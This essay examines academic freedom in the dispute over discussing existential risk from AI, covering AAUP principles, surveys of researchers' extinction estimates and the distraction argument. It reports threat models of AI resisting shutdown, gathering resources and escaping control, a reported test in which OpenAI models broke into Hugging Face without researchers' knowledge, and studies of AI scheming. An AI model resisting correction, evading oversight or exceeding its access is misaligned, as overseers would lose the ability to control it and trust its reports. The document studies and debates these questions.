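# Academic freedom and the dispute over discussing existential risk from AI

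## What is the dispute, and what does academic freedom protect?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Some researchers think this possibility deserves serious study and public discussion. Others reply that the discussion is speculative and harms work on the damage AI systems already do, and some of them have asked for the discussion to stop. The dispute involves academic freedom because people on both sides say that universities, funders, companies or governments have pressured them over what they say.

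The best-known expression of the first view is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in a preamble that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

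Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements of the second view, mostly from the press and blogs. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, questioned in June 2023 how far fears of extinction deserve serious attention. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is "very unlikely and speculative" and takes the focus away from things that matter now. Her second complaint has a name, the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, also said that current problems deserve full attention. So company executives turn up on both sides, and a person's employer is a poor guide to what that person thinks about extinction. (Uuk works for the Future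 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. That is a reason for some care with the paper's verdicts on the critics, less so with its quotations.)

### Existential risk and present harms

The usual definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. Examples include a pandemic that somebody engineers with an AI system's help and that kills everyone, an AI system that escapes human control and wipes out the species, and a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever, although people would survive it. Swoboda and colleagues found that people in this dispute mostly mean extinction, and that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. This causes trouble because evidence that AI could help somebody kill ten thousand people is not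 evidence that it could help kill everyone.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, and they can be very large. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, one of the critics in the same paper, lists misinformation that AI amplifies, biased training data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy. An example of bias would be a hiring program that rejects women because it learned from the past decisions of a firm that did.

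Writers on extinction usually describe two routes to it. One is misuse, above all for weapons. Researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. Turning such a molecule into a weapon would take much more work, and even then a chemical weapon would fall far short of causing extinction. The other route is loss of control over a system that pursues its own goals. The argument is that people struggle to specify exactly what they want, and a system with a slightly wrong goal would still have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it could also improve its own design until it became a superintelligence, far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, people could no longer correct the mistake. Nobody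 has built a superintelligence, and Mitchell doubts that one would be indifferent to human values.

### AI safety and AI ethics

The two views correspond roughly to two research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about extinction, and to the later paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into engineering problems. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in deployed systems. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect the institutions and historical inequities behind the system and ask whose interests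 the objective served.

AI safety research is broader than the study of extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how the two fields treat harm to Black communities, includes a count of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 72% of them concern three topics: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training (training it to behave as intended). A researcher can work on all of these without any belief about extinction. Some surely chose these topics because they fear it, but a count of topics cannot show researchers' motives.

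Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same community. That figure depends on how people are sorted, and their table also shows that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade some 3,500 papers on how they treat the other field. The model classed 95.4% as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", their term for direct efforts to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational. "Disengagement" is a strong word for what the model measured, since a paper on bias in face recognition may have no reason to mention extinction. But the results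 suggest that open attacks are rare in the research literature. The critics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and Swoboda and colleagues found few scholarly papers that argue it in full.

### The texts on academic freedom

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to research, teach and publish without outside interference, subject to the standards of their discipline. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) set out its version in the year of its founding, when a committee of professors wrote the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. The committee separated three things:

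- freedom of research;
- freedom of teaching within the university;
- freedom of extramural speech, which is what a scholar says in public as a citizen, outside research and teaching.

The committee left out freedom of research because it considered that freedom already well protected. Disputes arose over extramural speech, which was a factor in all five cases that AAUP committees had recently investigated.

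The committee justified this freedom by arguing that a university that appeals to the public for support holds a public trust, so its trustees have no moral right to bind a professor's reason or conscience. It compared professors to federal judges, whom the president appoints but whose decisions he does not control. It also argued that legislators and the public need expert advice, which loses its value if people suspect that professors are repeating the opinions of whoever pays for the university.

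The committee claimed this freedom only for conclusions reached through "competent and patient and sincere inquiry". It wanted fellow scholars to judge whether a professor had met that standard, because it thought trustees lacked the competence and might have other motives. It claimed absolute freedom for the profession, not for whatever an individual scholar might say. The committee also thought the direction in which an unwelcome opinion departs from accepted ones did not matter, because the danger is the same whenever a scholar differs from the authorities. By that reasoning, a professor who warns of extinction and one who calls the warning a fantasy have the same claim to protection.

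Twenty-five years later the AAUP agreed on a shorter text with the Association of American Colleges, giving the colleges a say in the rules. Their *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* gives teachers, including university researchers who do no teaching, full freedom in research and publication as long as they perform their other duties adequately. Teachers may discuss their subject freely in the classroom but should not bring in unrelated controversial material. The two associations explained in 1970 that they did not want to discourage controversy, only the persistent intrusion of unrelated material. A lecture on extinction risk from AI would fit easily into a course on machine learning, but a chemist who kept returning to the topic in a course on polymers would have a weaker case.

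Under the 1940 text's provision on extramural speech, professors who speak as citizens should be free from institutional censorship or discipline, but they should be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they are not speaking for the university. Under a rule the AAUP adopted in 1964, an opinion can be grounds for dismissal only if it clearly demonstrates that the professor is unfit to serve, so a breach of those duties is not enough by itself. The final decision should also take the professor's whole record into account.

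Outside the United States, the main text is the Recommendation concerning the Status of Higher-Education Teaching Personnel, which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, adopted on 11 November 1997. Donald Savage, writing for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, describes it as the first UN-sanctioned international statement on the rights and responsibilities of university teachers. It covers freedom to teach and discuss, to do research and publish the results, and to express opinions about one's own institution, all without institutional censorship. It also covers labour rights and the role academics should have in running their universities. Unlike a treaty, the Recommendation does not bind states. It may soon change, as UNESCO (2026) gave a group of experts 18 months from February 2026 to help draft a revision, and UNESCO's *Session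 Program* lists a special committee meeting on it in July 2027.

### Free speech, and employees of companies

*The Foundations of Academic Freedom* (Reichman, 2025) explains how academic freedom differs from free speech, though people often treat it as free speech for professors. Free speech is a civil right that covers even nonsense, and nobody has to meet a discipline's standards to exercise it. Academic freedom belongs to the profession as a whole, and the profession's principles limit it, so a scholar has no right to publish blatant nonsense as research and still expect a job. A university that refuses to hire an astronomer because her papers are bad infringes neither freedom, since judging scholarship is part of its job. The two freedoms do overlap in American law, where the Supreme Court in 1967 called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment.

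Because academic freedom is tied to disciplines, professors have more protection for extramural speech outside their own subject than for speech within it. An essay in The New Republic gives the example of a historian and an electrical engineer who both deny the Holocaust, which shows that the historian is unfit for his post but only that the engineer is a crank. Similarly, a professor of literature who declares that AI will kill everyone within the year risks less, in principle, than a professor of machine learning who does the same. Neither would show unfitness by taking a side on a question that divides competent researchers. The rule depends on knowing which discipline a claim belongs to, which is unclear here. Whether AI could cause extinction is partly a question about machine learning, weapons, politics and philosophy, and specialists in one of these fields may judge the standards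 of another harshly. The university itself may stay out of the dispute under a policy of institutional neutrality, taking no position as a body so that its members are free to do so.

Company employees do not have academic freedom, because the 1915 argument for it does not apply to them. The AAUP's committee contrasted the public trust with a private employer's relation to his employees, and it said that professors were appointed by the trustees but were in no proper sense their employees. A company does not ask for public support as a place of impartial inquiry. It hires researchers for its own purposes, and it may ordinarily decide what they work on and what they publish in its name. The First Amendment does not help them much, because it restrains the government rather than private firms. Employees can have other protections, for instance in their contracts or in whistleblowing laws, but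 these have a different basis and are usually narrower. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Some researchers have both university and company affiliations. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. The AAUP's 1940 text requires only that professors who do research for money reach an understanding about it with their university, so a lot depends on what they agree.

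### What it means that a researcher "may" discuss a subject

Arguments about whether people "may" talk about extinction from AI, or "may" dismiss it, often go wrong because "may" has at least five meanings.

| A researcher "may" discuss a subject if... | Who decides | What a refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| the law allows it | legislatures and courts | a ban, a prosecution |
| the employer allows it | university administrators, company managers | a blocked paper, discipline, dismissal |
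| someone will fund it | public agencies, foundations, donors, companies | a rejected application, or no programme to apply to |
| a journal will print it | editors and reviewers | a rejected paper |
| colleagues will respect it | other people in the field | ridicule, missing invitations, a lukewarm reference |

Academic freedom deals mainly with the second sense. A professor who faces dismissal can ask for written charges and a hearing before other scholars. None of the AAUP's rules guarantees anyone a grant, a publication or the good opinion of colleagues. It would be strange if they did, because a discipline applies its standards through funding panels, reviewers and colleagues. They should turn down a paper on extinction if its argument is poor, but not because the subject embarrasses them, though the author usually gets much the same letter either way.

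Most of the dispute concerns funding, publication and respect. The organisers of the 2023 statement wrote that the worst risks are difficult to talk about, which is a complaint about the reception speakers expect, not about a prohibition. On the other side, Mitchell objects to where people direct their attention, which could change without a ban. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the conflict as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding, in which each community also polices who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve money. Restrictions imposed by law or employers matter too, especially for people who work at AI companies, and they are easier to prove because somebody has to issue an order. Funding, publication and respect can restrict discussion without one. A researcher who expects a rejected grant or ridicule from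 colleagues may choose another topic, and this self-censorship leaves no decision that anyone can appeal.

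## Did AI researchers avoid the subject of extinction, and what do they think now?

The evidence that AI researchers avoided the subject of extinction is mostly testimony, because people who keep quiet about a view leave little written record of it. The most direct testimony comes from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute. He told the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was a "taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He thinks this delayed the public conversation about the risk by years.

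### Was there a taboo?

In 2012, Hinton's online lectures persuaded Krueger that deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems, might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He already worried that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he hoped the experts had good reasons not to worry. Instead, he told the committee, he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". This complaint differs from the one about careers, because researchers who have never thought about extinction are not censoring themselves when they fail to mention it.

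In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist article, Krueger writes that he believes researchers dismissed the risk mainly for cultural and historical reasons. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, although in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. On this account, researchers could have ignored the subject without being afraid to discuss it.

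Krueger has a stake in the dispute. He runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and he asked the committee for immediate action to slow or pause AI development. The claim that fear silenced experts supports that request. His opening statement named nobody who had lost a post or a grant. He also says he has talked about extinction at every chance for over a decade, and in that time he became an assistant professor at Cambridge and later a professor in Montreal. One successful career is weak evidence about people who left the field or never entered it, but researchers who raised the subject were evidently not always penalized.

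Others have described a similar atmosphere. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, wrote that some circles worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such risks, so they had much the same interest as Krueger. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' attitude to the AI safety community with the suspicion people feel towards someone who is trying to recruit them to a religion. She said this in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also pays for a lot of AI safety work.)

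The philosopher Huw Price uses the term "reputation trap" for a subject so disreputable that merely examining it damages a scholar's standing. Such a trap can sustain itself, because if respected people stay away, the subject falls to outsiders with less to lose, and any weak work they produce confirms its bad name. Scholars who want to check whether the subject has merit have to accept the damage to their standing before they find out. If extinction from AI was in such a trap, the shortage of good academic papers about it would be poor evidence that the worry is baseless. Perpetual motion machines, however, have an equally bad name and deserve it. Price's idea explains how a discipline could neglect a serious risk, but finding out whether it did still requires examining the arguments.

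One example of public ridicule dates from 2016. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, to a loose group of people who had voiced fears about AI. They included Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The foundation called them "alarmists", as Symons reports in *Artificial concerns?*, and the journal Nature answered with an editorial in defence of "legitimate concerns". Nature's editors wrote that machines might improve themselves beyond human control and that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". They objected to treating every concern as a version of it, though, and went on to surveillance and mass unemployment. (In 2023 the same journal ran an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday.)

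The award is weak evidence of a taboo. It was a joke about two very famous men whose careers did not depend on computer science departments, and a leading scientific journal took their side. A doctoral student choosing a topic might still have seen it as a reason to avoid the subject.

A survey from the same year suggests that researchers took the possibility more seriously than the joke implied. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked machine learning researchers how a machine that outperforms humans at every task would affect humanity in the long run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome. But half of them gave at most a 40% chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at ever greater speed, was broadly correct.

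Researchers can answer a questionnaire without risking their standing, so a median of 5%, in a field where people rarely spoke about extinction, could mean that many were holding back. It could also mean that they gave a number only because they were asked for one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods gives some support to the second explanation. In the 2023 round, respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar, so that answer need not reflect a hidden conviction. Measuring directly whether researchers held back would require a survey that asks them if they have ever withheld a view on extinction, and why.

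### From fringe to front page

Krueger told the committee that he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. A taboo can survive even if half the people in a department privately disagree with it, as long as each of them expects to be alone, and a public list of names shows them that they are not.

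More than a dozen assistant professors in AI signed the statement, a rank that in North America usually comes before tenure. They must have judged the risk acceptable, perhaps because Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues declined to sign, or how many of those declined out of fear rather than disagreement.

Attitudes within universities have changed a lot. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded work on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in AI safety with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. This is good evidence that AI safety research has become more accepted, but weaker evidence that extinction has become a more accepted subject, since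 most safety papers are about other things.

Some suspicion remains, much of it about how the AI safety community works. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and rediscover existing methods. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong, an internet forum, instead of going through peer review. Krueger himself wrote there that some of the forum's claims make established academics place its users on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. They argued that close-knit researchers who expect rogue behaviour may read too much into what they see.

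These complaints are about evidence and method, and they don't show that the subject is taboo. An author who writes about extinction risk may find that hard to believe, because people were recently comparing the subject to a religion.

Outside universities, the "doomers", as their opponents call people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, according to a Bloomberg article that the Greek site Insider.gr reported on. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction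 debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Others followed within days. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech report on the series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high.

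The academic paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) opens by stating that the question has moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". People do now discuss it more openly, but the September headlines don't show that most AI researchers agree with Hubinger. The people who spoke up work mainly on safety at a few companies, and Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Surveys cover the views of other researchers.

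### What AI researchers answer when asked for a probability

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), drew on a similar population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, for which AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026, almost two years after researchers filled it in. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

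| Asked in | Who answered | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors from two machine learning conferences | chance that machines better than humans at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 researchers from the same two conferences | much the same | 2% |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
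| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six venues | same as 2023 | 10% |

The median doubled between the last two rounds, but opinion probably moved less than that. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2024, with all the wordings combined, 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of a few percentage points can move the median from 5% to 10% if it takes the share who say 10% or more past half.

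The 2024 mean, about 18%, was much higher than the median because 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more. Many headlines have wrongly reported these figures as the chance that AI kills everyone, when the question also includes permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher could answer 50% and still put the chance of extinction at zero if they expect people to survive in comfort under machines that they can never again overrule.

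Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that AI Impacts had written many of them from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

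Dietterich's complaint about the built-in assumption is fair for the question used in 2016 and 2019, which assumes that such a machine arrives. It does not apply to the general question about future AI advances, since anyone who thinks the machine impossible can lower their answer. His doubt about how people arrive at their answers is harder to dismiss. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time, and others estimated it within a hundred years. The median was 5% in both groups. Perhaps they expect anything so drastic to happen within a century or not at all. But people may also write "5%" when they mean "unlikely, though I would not rule it out".

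Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, does not claim that the answers are reliable forecasts. She argues that many people used to assume that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and that the surveys prove this assumption wrong. She is right, though the surveys can support little more than that. They show that a large share of AI researchers do not rule out a disaster on this scale, but they do not measure how likely it is.

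### Who was missing from the answers

If sceptics decline to take part, as Dietterich did, and worried people accept, the surveys will overstate researchers' concern. Only 15% of those invited answered in 2023, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts tried to limit any such bias by paying respondents and by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. Based on a tiny informal poll, it guesses that at most 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions.

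The effect of that would be small. Since 85% of those invited did not take part, a tenth of them is 8.5% of the whole list. If all of these people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble those who took part, the true median lies at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer was still 5% by AI Impacts' figures. The calculation depends on the other non-respondents resembling the participants, which nobody can fully check. Women, for example, took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes. People with first degrees from Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities.

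The finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject is better evidence. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median was the same. So enthusiasts did not produce the headline number. (Dietterich could reply that a number which does not change when people have thought about the question is not worth much, and he would have a point.)

AI Impacts also never invited researchers who don't publish at the six venues from which it takes its list. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell), pointed out that these venues don't include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. Leaving out ethics researchers may raise the median and having too few company researchers may lower it,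 although neither group has a single opinion.

Another concern is that AI Impacts has received funds from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and counts extinction from AI among its priorities. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has no reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Donors probably did not change the answers of the 2,778 respondents, but they have more influence on which questions get funded.

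### Half say 10% or more, and 3% name it as their main worry

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all this. It asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of replies by hand, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". Of 3,718 replies, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%.

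The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, probably some decades from now, and be certain that fake videos are already distorting elections. If AI Impacts asks her for a probability, she joins the half who say 10% or more. If UCL asks what worries her most, she says misinformation and is not among the 3% who put extinction first. Her answer to UCL doesn't mean she dismisses the risk of extinction, and nearly all researchers could give it a 10% chance without any of them naming it as their main worry.

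The AI Impacts survey of 2024 asked the same population about both the probability of extinction and their level of concern about different risks. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For a powerful AI system with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. Researchers gave extinction or disempowerment an 18% chance on average, but they were still more likely to worry about deepfakes. This is consistent with UCL's results, although 46% is far higher than 3%.

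Karanam sorted the UCL replies into fifty categories, and almost all of them had low percentages. Bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and environmental harm 1.3%. The 3.4% for existential risk therefore doesn't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction, any more than the 4.5% for bias shows that they are unconcerned about bias. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn. Another 4.0% of replies concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up to 10.4%, about level with malicious use. This sum is generous, since one reply could fall under several categories and someone who worries about alignment may not have extinction in mind. Merging categories also raises the totals for other concerns, and nearly 25% of replies mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

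Karanam is right that most researchers, when free to choose the topic, talk about how people use AI today rather than extinction. That is evidence against the claim that extinction is the profession's main concern. But her title claims more than the question can support, because the team did not ask respondents whether they were concerned about extinction.

UCL's sample has a weakness too. AI Impacts compares its own survey with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which appears from its size to be the UCL survey. It reports that the 2025 survey had a 4% response rate and that the survey's team did not explain how it chose whom to invite. AI Impacts is a competitor, but a low response rate is a problem regardless of who reports it.

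It is still odd that respondents who wrote down 10% ranked misinformation as the greater concern. A 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to some 800 million deaths on average, and a person who firmly believed that number would surely worry about it more. Some respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than death, and others may expect the danger to arrive after their lifetimes. People are also bad at worrying in proportion to probabilities. Still, the simplest explanation for many of them is Dietterich's, that they wrote down 10% without working out what it implies.

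### Other groups, other numbers

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A high figure is unsurprising from this group, since people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to make a career of studying it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a Forecasting Research Institute tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure would be lower even if both groups held the same views, because it excludes permanent disempowerment.

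Some surveys in the same news reports do not measure extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. But the threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. When the experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts evidently do not divide into separate camps over future and present harms.

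The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, a month after the Coxon affair. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. With 103 respondents, each figure could easily be off by nine or ten points, even if the sample were random.

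A researcher's estimate of the risk also doesn't determine what they want done about it. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

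## What is the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms?

In June 2023, about a month after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of actual risks is constructive. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply to the editorial, quotes both lines and urges the journal to reconsider.

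Swoboda and colleagues summarise two reasons that Nature's editors gave against talk of an AI doomsday. The first is that it encourages nations to race to develop AI, and that this race brings investment to technology companies, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risk and regulation, so that other people go unheard.

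Both reasons could be true without anyone losing interest in present harms. An arms race would itself be a harm, and executives could dominate a debate about bias as easily as one about extinction. The distraction argument is the headline's further claim that talk about future risks comes at the expense of present ones. People mean several things by this, and a reply to one version often doesn't answer the others.

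### Attention is limited

The simplest version of the argument is that people can only worry about so much. In *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter, both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in May 2023 by writing that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention" from the dangers AI poses now. Their examples include misinformation and environmental harm. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers from ChatGPT because they looked human but were usually wrong, and a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They also deny that AI is on a path to surpass human intelligence, so they consider any attention to extinction wasted.

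In *AI and the falling sky*, the ethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, but they argue that the story is so gripping that people give it too much weight. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker says she worries most about "where the spotlight isn't". She points out that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a racist algorithm will deny them parole. If she is right, the people with the most influence over the debate are also the least likely to notice the harms it leaves out.

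Jecker and colleagues think the debate also neglects other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They find it inconsistent to halt AI development over extinction while doing little about these. It is fair to ask for consistency, although someone could achieve it by doing more about nuclear weapons. Jecker and colleagues go too far when they write that most discussions of existential risk from AI ignore the other threats, because the one-sentence 2023 statement, which they quote, mentions pandemics and nuclear war.

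They also cite a Nature poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom named immediate concerns. For example, 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding. But the poll was about the use of AI in science, so respondents had little reason to bring up existential risk.

### The risk is too speculative to guide policy

Other critics object that nobody can make sensible policy for a risk this uncertain. In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. (Three of the four belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where David Krueger also works, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.) Because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and cables, they argue, a machine that killed everyone would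 destroy its own supplies unless somebody had first automated the whole economy. Each step towards that automation, they add, would give people a chance to intervene.

Richards and colleagues think that until then, too much is unknown to plan for, and that rules for imaginary systems can do damage. A law against releasing AI models openly might keep a rogue system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

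This version of the argument relies on people getting a warning in time and acting on it, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Developers already find abilities in their models that they did not predict. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading company joined. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence could hack or manipulate its way past most obstacles, though that claim is no easier to check than the ones Richards and colleagues complain about.

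Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined how well academic authors support their warnings about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and got 233 results on the subject. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not focus on it, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

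Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed assume AI will become conscious or sentient without showing how. Estimates of when AI will escape control, and how likely that is, are very common, but almost no paper discusses what such an AI would need, such as chips, investment and political support. The researchers call these futures "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. They conclude that policymakers need not give these futures priority.

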